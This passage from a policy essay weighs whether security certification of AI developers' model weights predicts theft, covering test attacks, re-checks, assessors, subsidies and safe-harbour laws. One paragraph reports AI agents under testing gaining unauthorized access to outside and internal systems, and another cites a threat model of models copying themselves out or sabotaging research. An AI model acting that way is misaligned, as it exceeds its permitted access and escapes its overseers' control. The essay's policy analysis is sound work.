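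Criminals have also hijacked other companies' accounts with AI providers and resold the access. Greig reports that some victims have lost more than $100,000 in a single day. Attacks like these affect many companies that use or host AI models, so researchers might find several hundred certified and uncertified firms to compare. The comparison would test certification at SL1 or SL2, but not at the higher levels.

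A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights, by training its own model on the first model's outputs. This is called distillation. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a joint report two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer could keep its weights safe and still lose a good part of their value through distillation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect.

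AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic also entered outside organizations' systems without authorization in 2026, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports a fourth case at Anthropic, and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems.

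The SL5 draft treats models that might copy themselves out of the developer's systems or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat. Many of its defences against state attackers would also help against such models, but it has no measures specific to them yet. A certificate for the security of model weights need not cover systems under test, so the public could learn nothing about this risk even from an accurate certificate.

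### Repeated attacks by independent teams

If breaches are too rare to be a useful measure, a government could measure something that happens more often. The results of attacks by hired testers come closest to measuring what a security level is supposed to mean.

Such tests need far fewer observations. If testers succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at uncertified developers and 10 per cent at certified ones, about 30 attempts in each group would usually reveal the difference. Six attempts at each of ten developers, five in each group, would be enough to reach that number. Somewhat more would be needed in practice, because a team that gets into a company once can probably get in the same way again unless the company fixes the weakness.

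OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* shows how a developer can measure an improvement in protection without waiting for a real theft. The company tested whether attackers could recover its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training a rival model. Its automated attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

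However, the test concerned reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on its own models. OpenAI's own attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, but attacks it hasn't thought of may succeed much more often. Outsiders are useful partly because they try different things. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint found a flaw that let them move OpenAI models' reasoning from one model to another.

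A developer could manipulate the results by restricting the tests. It might forbid the team from bribing staff or entering buildings, announce the dates in advance, or hire a team with a reputation for finding little. The certificate should therefore state what the team was allowed to try and how much time and money it had. A developer could also fix the faults a team reports without fixing their cause, as Coupang did.

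Whoever supervises the tests can also test the testers, for example by planting ten weaknesses that a team doesn't know about. If the team finds only four, a clean report from it is poor evidence of security. Another check is to send two teams separately. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it probably finds about half of what is there, which suggests a total of

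12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different weaknesses between them, so about four would remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

There is good evidence that test attacks expose faults that certifiers miss, as they did on the websites with security seals. We don't know whether developers that resist such attacks also suffer fewer thefts, and we may never know, because so few thefts are known. The tests are also least convincing at SL4 and SL5.

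### Unannounced re-checks

A surprise visit tests whether the controls a developer described are in place on an ordinary day, and the inspector doesn't have to test every control. If a developer was certified against 40 controls and has let four lapse, an inspector who tests ten at random will find at least one of the lapses about 70 per cent of the time. Two such visits will find at least one about 91 per cent of the time, if the developer has repaired nothing in between.

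Of the substitutes considered here, re-checks have the best experimental support, because they were part of the Gujarat reform that led auditors to report more truthfully. But a developer that does have every control in place may still be vulnerable to attack by a state.

Surprise inspections are also hard to arrange at an SL5 site. An inspector would have to go through the strictest vetting months earlier or accept an escort from the developer who could influence what the inspector saw. Vetting a pool of inspectors in advance and picking one shortly before each visit would solve most of this problem.

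A developer could still game the inspections, because it decides which of its models need SL5 protection. It could leave a new model off the list until after an inspection.

### Continuous technical measurement

Instruments can record how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, which code runs on those servers and how many copies of the weights exist. These records address the biggest weakness of a yearly certificate, that it describes the past. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. For example, a finding that two people must approve every copy of the weights would lapse if a software update removed the second approval.

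The developer normally owns the instruments, so it could leave some servers unmeasured or alter the records. A sensor may also fail, as Equifax's did, and an unmonitored network can appear free of attacks when it isn't. Hardware that cryptographically proves which code it is running would let an outsider check part of this without trusting the developer, but existing AI chips only partly support it.

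Even perfect proof of this kind would leave a gap, because every reading could be normal during a theft. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker may combine individually authorized operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and discusses dedicated hardware for holding weights. Such a device would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it works as designed. Such a proof would be better evidence of protection than any audit of procedures, but only of protection against attacks on the device.

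Outside scans of ordinary organizations' networks have predicted breaches, which is encouraging for efforts to measure security. But those scans detect signs of carelessness, which probably varies a lot among thousands of organizations and much less among ten developers with large security teams.

### Assessors who work at the developer

An assessor who is at the developer every day can see things that an annual visitor can't, such as whether anyone responds to a warning during a busy week or how often managers grant exceptions to the rules. Such an assessor might have seen that Target was not acting on its warnings.

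A resident assessor might become too friendly with the developer's staff. Factory auditors reported fewer violations on return visits, and a resident would know the staff far better than those auditors did. The developer could also hold sensitive discussions away from the assessor. Rotating assessors would help with the first problem, as would some of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend, such as a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

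Resident assessors also create a security risk. An assessor with access to every team would weaken the separation between teams that protects research know-how, and would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. An assessor who could see logs, approvals and incident records, but not the research itself, could still do much of the job but would miss what staff say to each other.

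Resident assessors have the weakest direct evidence of the four. No one appears to have tested them at AI developers in an experiment like the one in Gujarat, and the factory audits give reason to worry.

### How far an auditor has to trust the developer

All four methods depend on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second, which involves more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from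 more demand for audits, but calling the top two levels infeasible does little to promote audits.

A certificate for AI security would therefore need two ratings, one for the attacker that the developer's defences should stop and one for how thoroughly someone checked them. A developer certified at SL5 under the first assurance level would be making a large claim with little independent evidence. A government might learn more from an SL3 certificate under the second level.

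### The case for certifying anyway

Even if certification can't predict theft by a state, it sets a minimum standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. If a certified level were required, the second group would have to meet at least the items on its checklist. An auditor can verify most of RAND's SL3 checklist, and much of it would also help against ordinary criminals like those who attacked Fireworks.

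A failed assessment is more informative than a passed one. If an auditor finds copies of the weights on employees' laptops, the developer isn't at SL3, whether or not anyone has stolen them. A certificate with strict minimum requirements could reliably identify some badly protected developers, even if it provides little evidence of how well the others would withstand an attack by a state.

To be certified, a developer also has to find out what it needs to protect. It must list its copies of the weights, the machines that hold them, and the people and suppliers who can reach them. Many of the firms Verizon assessed lacked a proper list of this kind for their card systems. The Mythos incident suggests that contractors' access belongs on the list.

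Certification may be most valuable for measures that take years, such as shielded data centres, staff vetting, and security features that developers must request before chip makers finish a design. A certificate due in 2029 would give a developer a reason to start on these now, and an auditor could check each year whether it had started.

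## Paying subsidies on a security certificate

A developer whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm. It may lose customers to a rival that runs the stolen model, but if the thief uses the model to break into hospitals or design weapons, most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. The developer therefore has less reason to pay for security than the public has to want it.

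Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million in lost business and everyone else $1.5 billion. A set of security measures costs $40 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 4. The average yearly savings are

developer: 0.06 × $500 million = $30 million

everyone else: 0.06 × $1.5 billion = $90 million

The developer won't spend $40 million to save $30 million, even though the measures are worth $120 million in total. A subsidy of slightly more than $10 million a year would make the spending profitable.

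A government could instead require the measures by law and leave the developer to pay for them. That seems fairer when the developer can afford to train a model like Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated cost of nearly $200 million. A subsidy is easier to justify if the developer is small, or if the measures take years to build and the government wants work to start before a law can pass.

### What each protected developer costs

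A certificate can be a sound basis for such a subsidy, even if it doesn't predict fewer thefts, as long as the developers that hold it really have the protection and many of them would otherwise have lacked it. If the subsidy led every developer to protect its weights properly, the certificate would no longer distinguish between developers, but the subsidy would have worked. A certificate that perfectly identified the safe developers would be a poor basis for a subsidy if they would all have been safe without it.

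Let s be the payment per certificate and g the additionality, meaning the share of recipients that gain protection they would otherwise lack. If the government pays N developers, it spends N × s and newly protects N × g of them, so

cost per newly protected developer = s / g

The table applies this to 20 certificates at $10 million each, a total of $200 million. It splits the remaining recipients equally between developers that were already secure and those certified in name only.

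| g | Newly protected | Already secure | Certified in name only | Cost per newly protected developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 2 | 2 | $12.5 million |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | $25 million |
| 0.1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | $100 million |

In the example above, each newly protected developer saves everyone else $90 million a year. The subsidy is therefore worth its cost to the public in the first two rows but not in the third. It breaks even when g is about 0.11.

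Re-checks can reduce the waste from false certificates, but not the waste from paying developers that were already secure. Suppose g is 0.4 and the government spends $1 million per developer on re-checks that expose all six false certificates. It then pays 14 developers instead of 20, including six that were already secure. With the re-checks, it spends $160 million, or $20 million for each of the eight newly protected developers. If the six with false certificates respond to the re-checks by doing the work properly, the government spends $220 million and newly protects 14 developers, at about $15.7 million each.

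To avoid subsidizing developers that already meet the certificate's requirements, the government would have to assess every developer before announcing the subsidy, then pay only for improvements. This penalizes developers that acted early and gives those expecting a subsidy a reason to postpone work they had already planned.

Nobody can observe g directly, because it depends on what recipients would have done without the money. When asked how far they would have adopted the controls anyway, British firms certified under Cyber Essentials gave a rating of more than 8 out of 10. If accurate, this suggests low additionality. The payment itself can also lower g by attracting firms that want the money but not the security, which weakens the certificate as a signal.

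### The payments for electronic health records

The closest precedent is the American "meaningful use" programme, which paid both doctors and hospitals. Between January 2011 and October 2018 it made about 1.55 million payments worth $37.9 billion, according to *Combined Medicare and Medicaid Payments by State* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Of that total, $24.8 billion came from Medicare and $13.1 billion from Medicaid, the country's two large public health insurance programmes.

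Security was a small part of what the government paid doctors to do. Under the first set of rules, a doctor had to meet 15 compulsory measures and five more from a list of ten. One of the 15 was to do the same security risk analysis as hospitals and correct any weaknesses it revealed. The measure cites a regulation under the federal health privacy law that already required such an analysis, so the government was in effect paying doctors to obey an existing rule. A doctor who joined in 2011 could receive up to $43,720 over five years. From 2015, doctors who did not meet the conditions received lower Medicare fees.

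Doctors reported their own compliance through a website. The HHS Office of Inspector General audited a random sample of 100 of the 250,470 doctors and other professionals whom Medicare had paid by June 2014 (*Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments*, 2017). Fourteen had not met the requirements or could not show that they had. The auditors estimated that $729 million, or about 12 per cent of the $6.1 billion paid, was improper. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from $402 million to $1.06 billion.

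Six of the 100 could not produce a security risk analysis. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent. Some of the six may have done the analysis and lost the paperwork. The quality of the other 94 analyses is a larger concern. The federal audits of 2016 and 2017 covered other organizations, and most of those had no in-depth analysis. A doctor can easily have a document called a risk analysis without having analysed much, and the $729 million probably doesn't include many payments to such doctors.

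CMS told the HHS Office of Inspector General that in 2013 it had started checking some claims before payment, and that it was choosing whom to audit by risk. The Office replied that these targeted audits were missing the kinds of error it had found, and it continued to recommend checking a random sample. The same advice would apply to audits of AI developers, since an agency that inspects only the developers it suspects can't estimate how many of the others hold false certificates.

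The estimate for hospitals is much lower, but it reflects errors in how hospitals and the agency calculated payments, so it doesn't show whether hospitals had met the security condition. In a later audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that $93.6 million of the $10.8 billion Medicare paid to acute-care hospitals between 2013 and 2017 was incorrect, or less than 1 per cent. Half of the 99 payments it sampled contained errors, mostly small ones.

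Even a perfect audit of this kind would leave g unknown, because a payment can comply with every rule and still go to someone who would have done the same without it. Researchers have estimated additionality for the records themselves. Julia Adler-Milstein's study compared 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 that were not. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, the study concluded that the $21 billion paid to acute-care hospitals was a significant driver of adoption, which would not have happened without the money. That seems too strong, because yearly growth in adoption also rose in the comparison group, from 0.1 to 3.3 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

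Economists who looked only at independent hospitals reached a less favourable estimate. By 2011, 77 per cent of these hospitals had electronic records, and they calculated that 67 per cent would have had them without the programme. Only 10 of every 77 adopters therefore adopted because of the payments, which makes g about 0.13. They put the cost of each additional adoption at $48 million. They also thought that adoption would have reached 77 per cent by 2013 anyway, which would mean the payments mostly brought adoption forward by two years.

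Two years could matter a lot for model weights, because a model may be far more dangerous to lose when it is new. But both estimates concern the use of electronic records, which officials can observe fairly easily. The payments' effect on security is harder to determine. Kwon and Johnson found fewer external breaches soon after hospitals attested, but hospitals received the money for a package of measures, so the result can't show what a payment for security alone would have achieved.

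### Legal protection instead of cash

A government can also reward security without spending money, by limiting what a firm owes after a breach. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists nine American states with such laws as of April 2026. Two of them, Tennessee and Nebraska, protect any private organization from class actions unless it was grossly negligent or worse. Oklahoma requires "reasonable safeguards". The other six refer to recognized standards:

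| State | In force | What the firm must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2010 | Comply with PCI DSS if it takes payment cards; otherwise encrypt personal data that leaves its systems | No liability for damages, barring gross negligence or intent |
| Ohio | 2018 | Keep a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognized standard | A defence against negligence and similar claims |
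| Utah | 2021 | Much the same as in Ohio | A defence against a wider range of claims |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Conform to a recognized standard | No punitive damages, barring gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa | 2023 | Much the same as in Ohio, with a minimum budget | A defence against negligence and similar claims |
| Texas | 2025 | Conform to a recognized standard; only firms with fewer than 250 employees qualify | No exemplary damages, which are meant to punish |

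These laws reward following a standard rather than holding a certificate. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* accepts programmes based on NIST SP 800-171, the ISO 27000 family and several other standards, and accepts PCI DSS if the firm also follows one of the others. How large the programme should be depends on the firm's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University, notes that the act sets no minimum level of security.

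A firm without a certificate has to convince a court that its programme conformed. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that this may be hard because some of the listed standards have no certification process. A certificate would presumably help, but the plaintiff could still argue that it was wrong.

The advantage of this arrangement over a cash subsidy is that the firm gets its reward only after a breach, when the people suing it have a strong reason to look for missing controls and will pay for the search. A firm with a false certificate could therefore lose the protection when it needs it. But the protection, like the fine reductions in South Korea, is worth more to a firm that expects a breach.

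Courts could also judge firms too harshly after a breach. If Nevada courts read "compliance" as strictly as Verizon's investigators did, hardly any breached firm would qualify for immunity, and the law would give firms little reason to improve. Under Ohio's "reasonably conforms" standard, a firm with trivial faults could more easily qualify for legal protection.

Iowa's law shows how a spending test can go wrong. According to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), to get the law's protection a firm must spend at least as much on its security programme as its "maximum probable loss" from a breach. A firm that could lose $5 million would have to spend at least that much. If the yearly chance of that loss is 3 per cent, the average loss is only $150,000 a year, so few firms would find the protection worth the price. Quinn Emanuel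 also thinks the requirement will make the law much less useful.

The public pays for these laws indirectly, because victims give up compensation. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that Ohio's law gives companies a way to avoid compensating people whose data they lose and encourages companies to do as little as possible. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

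No published study seems to have measured whether these laws reduce breaches. Ohio's legislature expected fewer lawsuits and quicker dismissals, both of which could happen without any improvement in security. Researchers who studied a related kind of law, which requires firms to notify people of breaches, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states adopted it.

Legal protection would probably do even less for AI developers. People harmed by an attack that used a stolen model may never learn which model it was, and they would struggle to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their loss. A developer that doesn't expect to pay damages gains little from legal protection. If it does expect to pay them, the protection removes a reason to secure the model's weights.

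### Four ways to pay

A government that prefers to pay subsidies has to decide what they depend on. It could pay the same amount for every certificate, pay more for higher levels, pay developers that withstand an independent test, or reimburse part of the cost of specific controls. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has tried these designs on AI developers.

| Design | Additionality | Ease of gaming | Cost of verification | Fairness to smaller developers |
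|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment per certificate | Low; developers closest to passing apply first | Easy, through a narrow scope or a lenient assessor | Low, if the government trusts the assessor | Generous, but may buy protection for weights of little value |
| Payment by level | Low at SL1 and SL2, high at SL5 | Easy near each threshold | Moderate at SL3, very high at SL5 | Poor; most of the money goes to the largest |
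| Payment on a test result | Moderate, if the government pays for improvement | Harder, if the government picks the testers and sets the rules | High, and rises steeply with the level | Fair, if the government pays for the tests |
| Reimbursement of controls | Moderate to high for costly controls that developers lack | Moderate, through inflated bills or unused equipment | Low to moderate | Good, if the money arrives early |

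**A flat payment** is the simplest subsidy to run but the easiest to waste. Developers that already meet the standard will apply first, because they only have to pay for the assessment. The amount is also bound to be wrong for many recipients, since $10 million may be more than a small developer needs to spend but only a fraction of a large developer's cost. The government would then get most of its protection at small developers, whose weights are least worth stealing.

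Under **payment by level**, subsidies for the highest levels are much more likely to fund protection that developers would not have added anyway. If current practice at every leading developer falls short of SL5, as the Institute for Security and Technology says, none of them could collect an SL5 payment for protection it already had. But auditors are least able to verify SL5. They can check SL1 measures cheaply, but most serious developers probably have those already. SL3 may be the best compromise, since some developers have made no public commitment to reach it and an auditor can check most of its measures.

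Large jumps in payment between levels can encourage inflated assessments. If SL3 pays $10 million and SL4 pays $50 million, a developer one measure short of SL4 stands to gain $40 million from a generous assessor. In Gujarat, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit even though no such payment was at stake. Smaller steps, such as a payment for each group of measures completed, would reduce the temptation. Payments also have to depend on how dangerous the model would be if stolen. Otherwise, small developers with ordinary models would be tempted to pursue levels they don't need to reach.

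**A test result** is closest to what the public wants to buy, but a single test is a weak incentive. Suppose the government pays $10 million to any developer whose defences stop a hired team. A developer that stops 70 per cent of such attacks receives $7 million on average, and one that stops 95 per cent receives $9.5 million. Improving from the first to the second earns it only $2.5 million. If the developer has to withstand five independent attempts, the chances of payment are

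0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 and 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

and the improvement is worth about $6.1 million. The better incentive comes at a price. With the full budgets in RAND's definitions, five attempts would cost as much as $5 million at SL3 and $50 million at SL4. The SL4 tests could cost five times as much as the subsidy.

The subsidy also gives developers a new reason to restrict the tests, so the government would have to hire the testing teams and decide what they may try. It could pay the teams a bonus for each successful break-in. Like the accuracy bonuses in Gujarat, these bonuses would reward the teams for finding the truth, though they would need rules against exaggerating small faults.

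**Reimbursement** lets the government choose controls that developers lack and wouldn't buy without help. It could cover part of the cost of dedicated hardware that limits how fast data can leave the servers, or of a shielded data centre. In the opening example, reimbursing slightly more than a quarter of the $40 million would be enough. Because the developer still pays the rest, it has a reason to avoid controls it considers useless.

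A developer could relabel ordinary spending as security or accept inflated bills from a supplier. Inspectors can more easily confirm that equipment exists than that anyone acts on its warnings, and failure to act on warnings was apparently the problem at Target. Holding back part of the subsidy until an unannounced visit a year later would help.

If a government reimbursed only controls "with proven effect", the list would be short. The best evidence supports ordinary measures, such as prompt updates and sensible settings, which most large developers presumably have. Evidence for controls against state attackers is mostly expert opinion, and RAND's experts disagreed even about limits on outgoing traffic. A government would therefore have to pay for some promising controls before anyone had proven them. It could test a control by funding it at some developers a year before others and having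 the same team attack both groups, though with so few developers the test would detect only a large effect.

Reimbursement with random re-checks looks like the best of the four options up to SL3, because the government can pay for the protections a company lacks without certifying the whole company. For SL4 and SL5, the government could reimburse facilities and hardware that take years to build and pay separately for test attacks by outsiders, without treating either as proof that the company could stop an attack by a state.

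### Penalties and advance payments

Any of the designs would need a penalty for false claims, because having to return the money is a weak deterrent when few developers face a re-check. Suppose inspectors visit a random fifth of recipients, always detect a false certificate, and make the developer repay its $10 million plus a fine F. Cheating loses money on average only if

0.2 × ($10 million + F) > $10 million

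so the fine has to exceed $40 million. With re-checks of half the recipients, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough. In the United States, a knowingly false claim for a subsidy would probably also fall under the False Claims Act, which would give employees a reason to report missing controls, as in the MORSECORP case.

Large fines and late payments are hardest on small developers. RAND's SL3 list includes the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2, which the Small Business Administration estimates cost a small contractor $593,800 to meet and certify. A small developer may not be able to raise that sum and wait a year for the government to repay it. A tax credit would not help a developer with no taxable profit unless the government paid it in cash. If the government paid part of the subsidy in advance, after an inspector approved the developer's plan, such developers could take part,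 but the government would lose some of that money when a developer failed before finishing the work.
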